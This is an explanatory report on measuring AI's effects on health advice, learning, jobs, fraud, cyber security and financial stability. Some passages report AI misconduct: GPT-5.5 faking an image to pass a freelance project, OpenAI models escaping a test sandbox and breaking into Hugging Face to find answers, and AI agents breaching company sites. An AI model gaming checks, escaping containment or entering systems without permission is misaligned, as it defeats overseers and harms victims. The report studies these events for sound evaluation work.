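But free text didn't always improve the score. In a second experiment, six models answered the four original emergency cases. They recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses in the exam format and 50% in free text. All the free-text answers graded as not urgent enough advised the patient to see someone the same day, which graders put in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many also told the patient to go to hospital if a certain symptom appeared. Only a study with patients could show whether patients would check for the symptom and go.

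Better design may fix part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. The four that interviewed users about their symptoms were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead the conversation. Accuracy meant having the correct diagnosis among the chatbot's top five, and it was measured only in the small share of users who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician. So the interviews helped the chatbots get the relevant information, but the experiment did not test whether users then made better decisions.

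### Learning

A student may do well with AI and still learn little, so researchers have to test students without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. During maths practice, one group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another had a tutoring version that used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton), and a third had no AI.

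According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, and students with an AI tutor solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI, but students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse. An earlier version of the study's paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

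The tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the large gain in practice scores did not lead to better test scores. A school that judged the two products by practice scores would conclude that both worked. The experiment covered only one subject, so it can't show whether students lose other skills. It also can't show whether those who fell behind later caught up.

AI can also affect students who don't use it themselves, and a study that tested only their teachers would miss such effects. FutureEd describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Türkiye in spring 2025. Alp Sungu, who worked on the experiment, thinks that teachers used AI to produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffered.

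### How long the results stay useful

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in a journal 16 months later, in February 2026. The researchers say in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. Hackenburg and colleagues were much faster, finishing their 2025 experiments in May and releasing the results in July.

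A product can change quickly while keeping the same name. In those experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. Evaluators should therefore record the exact version they test, and buyers should check that it matches the version they are being offered.

Findings about why an effect occurs may hold for longer than measurements of its size. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was in both the 2025 and the 2026 experiments, although most of the models had changed. Evaluators can include one model from the previous round in each new study. If people respond to the old model as they did before, a different result for the new one probably reflects a change in the AI. If they respond to the old model differently, the participants or their familiarity with chatbots may have changed.

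## Measuring effects on jobs and pay

A trial with users can show that an accountant finishes a set of accounts faster with AI, but not whether her firm then takes on more clients, lets her go home early or stops hiring trainees. Finding that out requires systemic-impact measurements. News reports about AI and jobs often mix up four measurements, so it helps to separate them first.

| Measurement | Invented result for accountants |
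|---|---|
| What AI can do on work tasks | AI prepares 60 of 100 sets of accounts to a professional standard |
| Occupational exposure | AI could do or speed up 40% of an accountant's tasks |
| Adoption | 30% of accountants use AI for those tasks |
| Employment and pay | Firms employ 2% fewer accountants than they would have without AI |

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI even though hardly anyone in it uses AI. Even if most of its workers use AI every day, it is possible that none of them will lose their jobs.

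### Tests on work tasks

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the kind of work that employers pay for, in 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. One task is to draw up a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and monitor. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

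In the first results, which covered 220 of the tasks, the best model matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Later models have exceeded 50%, and the best in an updated set of results reached about 74%.

More recent rankings compare models only with each other. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1,866, on a scale that fixes a reference model at 1,600. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons with the reference model (1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400))). The next two models are within 10 points of the leader, well inside the margin of error of about 25. A buyer can use this ranking to choose a model, but it doesn't measure whether any of them works as well as an experienced bookkeeper.

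AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the benchmark has 240 projects, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and $600 per project. The main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

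The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025, when the benchmark came out, to 15.8% in mid-2026, with Claude Fable 5. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for the newer figure is roughly 11% to 20%. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, so project length does not seem to explain the gap between the two benchmarks. The type of work probably matters more. Models still cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish some much longer ones in minutes. The time horizons that METR measures on software tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well models do freelance work in general.

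Grading is also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a judge could catch only by inspecting the 3D model.

Even a perfect score on either benchmark would not mean that AI could replace the people who do this work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. An accountant also has to work out what a client wants, chase missing receipts and notice when something looks wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions gave them less context.

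### From a score to time saved

A benchmark score doesn't directly give the time saved, because someone has to check the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model first and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. If she tries it once, always recognises bad work and has to redo it from scratch, then:

time with AI = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time without AI

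Suppose a task takes a person seven hours, checking the model's attempt takes one, and the person does the task whenever the model fails. If the model succeeds 74% of the time, the average time is 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours, a saving of 60%. With a success rate of 15.8%, the average is 6.9 hours, a saving of less than 2%. Below about 14%, using the model wastes time. A modest rise in a benchmark score can therefore matter a great deal to employers, but only if it crosses this threshold.

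### Occupational exposure

Exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used set in 2024, based on a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In one version, GPT-4 rated the tasks. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, counts half if the model would need additional software to do so, and otherwise counts as zero. If six of an occupation's 20 equally important tasks count fully and eight count half, its score is (6 + 4) / 20, or 0.5.

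An exposure score of 0.5 is equally compatible with AI replacing workers, making them more productive, or going unused, so it doesn't mean that half the jobs will disappear. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) warn in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs* that people often treat exposure as a stand-in for the risk of losing a job.

Exposure scores are more useful for deciding which occupations to study. A researcher can rank occupations by exposure and compare how employment has changed at the top and the bottom. A few outdated scores do little damage as long as the ranking is roughly right.

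### Adoption and developers' usage data

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because some count firms, some count workers and some count working hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, found that about 70% of firms use AI. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) gives a figure of 41% for Denmark, which it describes as the highest in the European Union. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* cites an August 2026 estimate that 40.5% of American workers use generative AI, but that it assists with only 5.3% of working hours.

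The share of hours is usually the most informative figure for effects on jobs, because counts of adopters don't distinguish a firm where one manager asks a chatbot to polish an email from one that has automated its whole billing department.

AI developers can see what people use their products for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations and separates uses in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. OpenAI took a different approach, working with the freelance marketplace Upwork. Their November 2026 study, *Work at the Frontier*, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

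These reports record behaviour, an advantage over surveys that rely on memory. But each covers only the customers of particular companies, and a conversation about invoices doesn't show whether the user's employer has cut its accounts department. Larger budgets for AI-related projects also don't show that freelancers as a group earn more. If clients now use ChatGPT for small jobs they used to post on Upwork, those jobs disappear from the data.

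### Young workers in American payroll data

Some of the most detailed evidence of an effect on employment comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

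Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

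The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not because those already employed left or lost their jobs at a higher rate than others. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, similarly suggest that AI may be affecting the American labour market through slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. A ministry that tracks only layoffs and the unemployment rate could miss a slowdown in hiring for years.

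The best evidence that AI is responsible for the gap comes from comparing occupations. Using Anthropic's index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task, but did not show the same pattern where Claude mostly assists. They suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which beginners have, more easily than knowledge from experience.

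There are also good reasons for doubt. In a longer series starting in 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation had a degree reduced the gap to 9.1 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. Employment trends in exposed and unexposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

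It isn't clear that the adjusted figure is better. Adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at work that people learn to do at university. But if graduates are struggling for some other reason, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Near-zero effects in Danish records

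In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used surveys in Denmark to identify which workers and workplaces had adopted AI. The surveys covered 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and software development. The second survey, in late 2024, included 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

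*Difference-in-differences* compares how two groups changed over time. If AI adopters' monthly pay rose from £3,000 to £3,150 while non-adopters' pay rose from £2,900 to £3,050, the estimated effect would be zero, because both rose by £150. The method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without AI.

Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%. The results were similar for people who used chatbots every day. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged the use of AI did not account for the decline.

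About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Adopters were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But people who were about to move to a better job may have been keener to try new tools, so AI didn't necessarily cause the faster growth.

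The Danish and American studies make different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and can mistake other changes in the exposed occupations for effects of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters in the same occupations, which can miss effects that both groups share. For example, if small businesses start drafting their own contracts with ChatGPT, law firms lose work whether or not they use AI, and comparing the firms with each other would not show the loss.

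Another weakness of the Danish comparison is that about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor provided the tools, which narrows the difference between the two kinds of workplace. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Still, if firms had been replacing young workers with their own chatbots on a large scale by then, the study should have found it.

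Evidence from other firms also suggests that early adopters did not cut jobs. In a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so to isolate AI's effect, they predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment at the firms that used it.

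### Call centres

Call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses because chatbots can answer many routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

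Eight falls in a row are unlikely to be noise, though they are not eight independent pieces of evidence, because each year-on-year comparison overlaps with the next. The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. The timing fits an effect of AI, but it would also fit customers moving to websites and apps, or companies cutting back on customer service to save money.

Some countries are still gaining jobs. The Philippine industry association reports that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Economists interviewed by Fortune (2026) say one reason is that AI makes it easier to sell services across language barriers. An earlier study found that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI helps a worker in Manila serve customers in Texas, it could reduce call centre employment in one country and increase it in another,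 and a global total would show only the net effect.

### Other causes, and layoffs wrongly blamed on AI

Several other changes affected labour markets around the time ChatGPT was released. Interest rates rose, technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, and remote work made it easier to move jobs abroad. Firms across the economy also began to hire and fire less. A slowdown in hiring hurts young people most, because many of them are looking for a first job.

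Evaluators can test such explanations by checking for results that they would expect from one cause but not from another. The gap for young Americans continued to widen after interest rates peaked, which is evidence against high rates as the main cause. The gap remains when technology firms are left out, which suggests that a slump in that industry isn't the only cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in work that requires no degree, which a shortage of graduate jobs alone wouldn't explain. None of these tests rules out a mixture of causes.

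Employers' own explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because a chief executive who says that AI has made 500 employees unnecessary sounds more impressive to investors than one who admits to hiring too many people in 2021. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over 80% of firms reported that AI had no impact on their employment or productivity in the previous three years, which is hard to reconcile with a large wave of AI layoffs before 2026.

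A journalist or regulator can check a firm's claim that AI replaced the workers it laid off by asking whether AI was already doing the work when the firm announced the cuts, whether the department still produces as much, and whether the firm has hired contractors or staff abroad to do the same work. Firms may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case AI is a cause of the layoffs but hasn't taken over the work.

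Layoff counts can also understate job losses. A firm that cuts its graduate recruitment from 50 a year to 20 has no layoffs to announce, and nobody can identify the 30 people it would otherwise have hired.

### The job arithmetic

A simple calculation shows how exposure, adoption and employment fit together. Take an invented occupation of one million people. AI could help with 40% of their working hours, 30% of that work is done where people have adopted AI, and AI saves half the time on it. The labour needed for each unit of output then falls by:

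0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%

If working hours per person stay the same, employment is one million × (1 + growth in demand) × 0.94.

| Growth in demand for the work | Jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 940,000 | −60,000 |
| 4% | 977,600 | −22,400 |
| 10% | 1,034,000 | +34,000 |

Employment stays level if demand grows by 1 / 0.94 − 1, or about 6.4%. If adoption doubles to 60%, the labour saving doubles to 12%, and demand has to grow by 13.6% to keep employment level.

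AI itself can increase demand by making the work cheaper. If wages are 60% of the occupation's costs and firms pass on all the savings, prices fall by 3.6%. Demand would then rise by 6.4% only if customers bought almost 1.8% more for every 1% cut in price. This might happen with translation, if many documents currently go untranslated because of the cost. It is less likely with tax returns, since most people need only one a year.

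The calculation also shows how an occupation can shrink without layoffs. Suppose 100,000 of an occupation's one million workers leave every year, and employers normally replace them all. Employers can cut 60,000 jobs in one year by hiring 40,000 people instead of 100,000. Employment then falls by 6%, but hiring falls by 60%, which mostly affects beginners.

The weakest assumption is that time saved leads to fewer hours of paid work. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. An employer may value those tasks enough to keep all its staff, in which case the result is better service or more output.

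Pay needs to be measured separately from jobs, and averages can mislead. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors at £25,000 and ten seniors at £50,000. If five juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises from £37,500 to about £41,700, though nobody has had a raise. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same workers over time or by comparing people in the same role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of an effect on base pay so far, but base pay leaves out bonuses and shares.

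### What a test before release can say about jobs

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure which work tasks it completes to a professional standard, how much each attempt costs and how much better it is than the last version. The developer can also run a trial in a few workplaces to estimate how much time people save after checking and correcting the results. These measurements help estimate two inputs to the calculation, the share of hours exposed and the share of time saved.

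A test before release can't measure adoption or demand. Adoption depends on regulations and on employers' budgets and willingness to reorganise, while demand depends on customers. In the invented occupation, the same model with the same test results led to 60,000 fewer jobs or 34,000 more. If a developer announces how many jobs its new model will eliminate, its benchmark scores support only part of that economic forecast.

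The results can still give useful warning. If a new model can do most of a payroll clerk's tasks for a few pence each, a labour ministry can start tracking vacancies for payroll clerks that month. A developer could also offer a new workplace product to a randomly chosen half of the firms on its waiting list and to the rest six months later, so that researchers could compare hiring in the two groups. Six months might be too short to see a change in total employment but long enough to see one in job advertisements.

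### Building the capacity to measure

Safety laws mostly leave out effects on jobs, so statistical offices and independent researchers have to do much of this work. In June 2026, a workshop in Brussels brought together economists, civil servants and civil society groups to decide what the European Union should track. Goodger and Wierzbicka report the four indicators that participants gave the highest priority:

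- Vacancies for junior jobs: these may show a change earlier than unemployment does, but a firm can advertise a job that it doesn't intend to fill.
- AI exposure and adoption by occupation: comparing the two would show where people actually use AI, though the adoption figures currently come from surveys.
- Changes in the structure of firms due to AI: a firm might, for example, employ fewer juniors for each manager, but it is hard to establish that AI was the reason.
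- The labour share of GDP: this is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it could reveal a shift from wages to profits. It also responds to many other things and says nothing about which workers lose.

The United Kingdom has an AI Economics Institute. Goodger and Wierzbicka want the European Commission to create a similar one in its employment department, with live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. The Commission has so far committed to an expert group on AI and the labour market. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they would update their main results monthly.

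The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Employers would judge which layoffs were AI-related, so the reports could repeat the errors in company announcements. A count of layoffs alone would also miss most of the change, since the American payroll data point to reduced hiring.

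In December 2026, a task force organised by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed a broader system. According to EconoTimes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would combine government, business and education data on AI adoption, hiring, wages and workplace changes. The proposal has no confirmed government funding.

The largest gap is in data on how people use AI. Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that only AI providers can collect reliable and comprehensive figures, and that these companies benefit when people assume AI will inevitably take over workplaces. They call for a law requiring providers to give researchers access. The most useful data would probably be monthly totals by occupation, region and type of task, which researchers could compare with payroll records without reading anyone's conversations. But providers often don't know a user's occupation or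 employer, so they would have to ask or infer these from the conversations. For business customers, a statistical office could instead match the provider's client list with its own employment records and release only the combined results.

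## Measuring fraud, financial instability and market power

Losses to fraud are easier to count than jobs that firms never advertised, because victims report them and banks keep records. But the records rarely show whether AI was involved. Financial instability and market power are harder to measure because they depend on the combined behavior of many firms and systems.

### Official fraud figures

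The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than a million complaints in 2025. Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

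The "AI-related" label means only that a complaint refers to AI, so it can miss fraud that used AI and include fraud that didn't. Someone who sends their savings to an online admirer may never suspect that a chatbot wrote the messages, and the FBI thinks many victims don't realise how much AI was involved. Someone who loses money on a fake "AI trading robot" will mention AI even if the criminals used none. Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses, so complaints like the second could inflate the total considerably. The FBI didn't use the label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures can't show whether the problem is growing.

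The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, because investment scams cause large losses with or without AI and are more common among the AI-related complaints. IC3 puts all investment losses at $8.6 billion, or about $118,000 per complaint, compared with $145,000 per AI-related investment complaint.

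UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts payment fraud losses in the United Kingdom at £1.28 billion in 2025, up 4%, and cases at 4.06 million, up 11%. The banks that supply these figures count defrauded cards and accounts, not people. They leave out failed attempts but include money they later recover. They sort losses by type of scam and payment, not by whether the criminals used AI.

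AI does not easily explain the pattern of British fraud losses. Losses from impersonation scams, fake invoices and messages from a fake chief executive fell to record lows, though voice cloning seems well suited to these crimes. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that losses from investment scams, by contrast, rose 40% to £221.5 million. AI may have helped these scams, but so may advertising on social media. The report's claims about criminals using AI appear in a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection. BioCatch's data show a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine institutions, but not how many involved AI.

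### Finding out whether criminals used AI

A better estimate would start from a random sample of cases. Investigators could collect the messages and recordings from, say, 1,000 frauds and look for signs of AI. Software that detects cloned voices makes mistakes, but if its error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

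Suppose the software flags 12% of the recordings, catches 80% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The true share of cloned voices is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. If the software really flags 10% of real voices, the true share is only about 3%. The software therefore needs testing on phone-quality recordings from the newest voice generators before anyone relies on the result.

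Written messages are harder to classify because a scammer can edit them, but people who have worked for the criminals can help. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scam operations, whose accounts indicated that language models were already in wide use. Most of the insiders were survivors of human trafficking whom the researchers found through charities and personal contacts. Their accounts are good evidence that criminals use AI, but they can't show what percentage of all romance scams involve it.

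### Experiments with scam messages

Controlled studies, unlike official figures, can measure whether AI makes a scam more effective. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password) in an experiment with about 7,700 people at a university. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) made a similar comparison.

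| Share of people who clicked | Generic or control emails | Personalised by AI | Personalised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Both studies found that personalised AI emails did much better than generic ones, but their results differ on whether AI matches a human expert. Click rates depend heavily on the participants and the messages, as the gap between 10% and 54% shows, so neither figure reliably predicts the rate in another workplace. The newer experiment used simple models that run on local computers, and BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a release from the institute behind the experiment, reports that participants had already received security training. Both facts suggest that a determined attacker could achieve a higher click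 rate.

Price matters more than skill here. Personalising an email with AI cost about $0.03, so at a 10% click rate, each click cost about $0.30. A person spending ten minutes on each email would get more than twice as many clicks per email but could write only about 50 emails in a working day.

How much harm AI adds depends on what criminals would have done without it. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 personalised AI emails and gets 1,000 clicks. If it would otherwise have sent 10,000 generic emails, it would have got 390 clicks, so AI added 610. If it would otherwise have written 500 emails by hand, it would have got about 121 clicks, so AI added about 879. An evaluator needs evidence of how criminals worked before AI to choose between these comparisons.

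More personal detail in an email doesn't always help a scammer. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails containing four levels of detail about their jobs. The odds that participants said they would click rose by 28% with each level, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the study measures what people think they would do, which might differ from what they would do when busy at work.

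Romance scams depend on weeks of conversation. In a seven-day simulation by Gressel and colleagues, 22 participants chatted with a person and with an AI system they believed was human. At the end, 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% for the human. The request was only to install a harmless app, and the difference amounts to about six people. The AI and the human also recommended different apps, so some participants may have preferred the AI's. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the romance scam conversations that the researchers gave them, probably because each friendly message looks innocent. A capability test that scores one message at a time would also miss these scams.

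None of these experiments measures stolen money. After clicking, a victim still has to hand over a password or make a payment, and the bank has to let the transfer through. In 2025, British banks stopped about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission. If criminals get twice as many clicks while banks get better at blocking payments, losses may not rise. Banks could study this last step by randomly assigning customers to different payment warnings and comparing how much each group loses.

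### Cyber attacks and their cost

Cheaper attacks make smaller targets profitable. If an attempt costs £2,000 and succeeds one time in ten, only targets worth more than £20,000 are profitable. If an AI agent cuts the cost to £5 with the same success rate, that threshold falls to £50, which would include many small shops. These figures are hypothetical, but Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports a campaign against more than 1,200 websites in which some successful break-ins cost about $50. Evaluators should therefore track losses at small firms separately, since the change might not show up in figures for large companies.

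The victims are also hard to count. A month before the Beinsure report, *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) described the security firm Gambit's findings about AI agents that also installed card-stealing software on shopping sites. The two reports may describe some of the same attacks, so adding 27 to 100 could count some companies twice.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) links the incident to OpenAI's decision to turn off safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

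The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports attempts to breach four more companies. OpenAI's description is narrower. It says the models used exposed login details to enter one account on each of four services, with no evidence of wider damage there. A count of companies breached could therefore be one or five, depending on how "breached" is defined. OpenAI gives no cost figure, which would have to include the investigation and the work staff put aside to deal with it.

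AI also makes defence easier. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to help detect the intrusion, and open models to reconstruct what happened. A large technology company can do this more easily than a dentist's office, so the average effect of AI on security may hide growing losses among firms without security staff. Government tests of hacking ability can show what an agent can break into, but estimating the damage requires records from the victims.

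Those records have large gaps. The FBI's AI-related figures include 16 complaints about ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The recorded losses for these complaints total $0, but the FBI's ransomware losses exclude lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no amount. A factory that shuts down for a week may therefore be recorded as having no loss.

Insurance claims fill some of the gaps, because insurers check the amounts before they pay. But claims cover only insured firms, and only losses above the excess, which the firm pays itself. If insurers exclude AI risks from their policies, as some are preparing to do, the claims data will also lack the cases that evaluators most want.

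Many firms also depend on the same suppliers, so one failure can hurt all of them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion directly and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. No AI or attacker was responsible, but the failure of a widely used AI model could spread in the same way.

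A regulator can measure this dependence by asking firms which AI suppliers they use, which suppliers those suppliers rely on, and which services would stop without them. Firms don't always know the answers, so a more reliable check is to switch off a model for an afternoon, with staff ready to step in, and record what stops working. A hospital may find, for example, that its backup chatbot runs on the same company's servers as its main one.

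### Financial stability

Banks and funds that use similar models may buy and sell at the same time. Suppose 50 funds each use an AI model that sells shares once the price has fallen by 5%, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who tests one fund's model sees a cautious decision with almost no effect on the market. But when the price falls by 5%, all 50 funds sell, and the total fall is 15%. If the funds' selling points were instead spaced 0.4 percentage points apart, starting at 5%, only one fund would sell, and the total fall would be 5.2%.

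Evaluators can measure how alike models are before anyone trades with them by giving them the same scenarios and comparing their decisions, particularly the wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with three equally plausible wrong answers, they would do so 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A bank that changes its AI supplier to differ from its competitors may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

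Models that make similar errors on exam questions won't necessarily cause a market crash. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people did and followed the crowd less, though the researchers could make them follow the crowd by telling them to maximise profit. The experiments used simple simulated trades, and the result doesn't rule out that models that ignore each other could still sell at the same time because they interpret the same news in the same way.

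Public bodies have mostly described these risks and proposed ways to monitor them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, named four weaknesses in a 2024 report: dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour in markets, cyber attacks, and poor models or data. In a second report, in October 2025, it suggested indicators for tracking these weaknesses but found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring. The International Monetary Fund proposed in October 2024 that authorities review the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and require large investors other than banks to disclose more about their use of AI.

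A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of financial firms were using AI. When firms named their suppliers, the top three cloud providers received 73% of cloud mentions, and the top three model providers received 44% of model mentions. Because these percentages count mentions, a bank that uses a model for fraud checks counts the same as one that uses it to summarise meetings. A regulator would learn more by asking how long each important service could continue without its supplier.

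In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act the same way in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI.

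The Bank already has a suitable method. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it gave about 50 banks, insurers and funds the same imaginary market shock and asked what each would do. It then worked out how their combined actions would move markets and asked them to respond again. This revealed sales that no firm had expected from the others. An AI version could feed the shock to the firms' actual models instead of asking managers to predict what the models would do. Its main weakness would be the choice of shocks, because models may respond alike to familiar crises but very differently to a new one.

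### Concentration in chips, cloud and models

A company has market power if it can keep prices high or impose poor terms without losing many customers. The figures quoted most often instead measure how concentrated AI resources and development are in a few countries. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel adds that companies in these two countries make nearly every leading general-purpose model, and that only a few countries control essential inputs to AI chip production.

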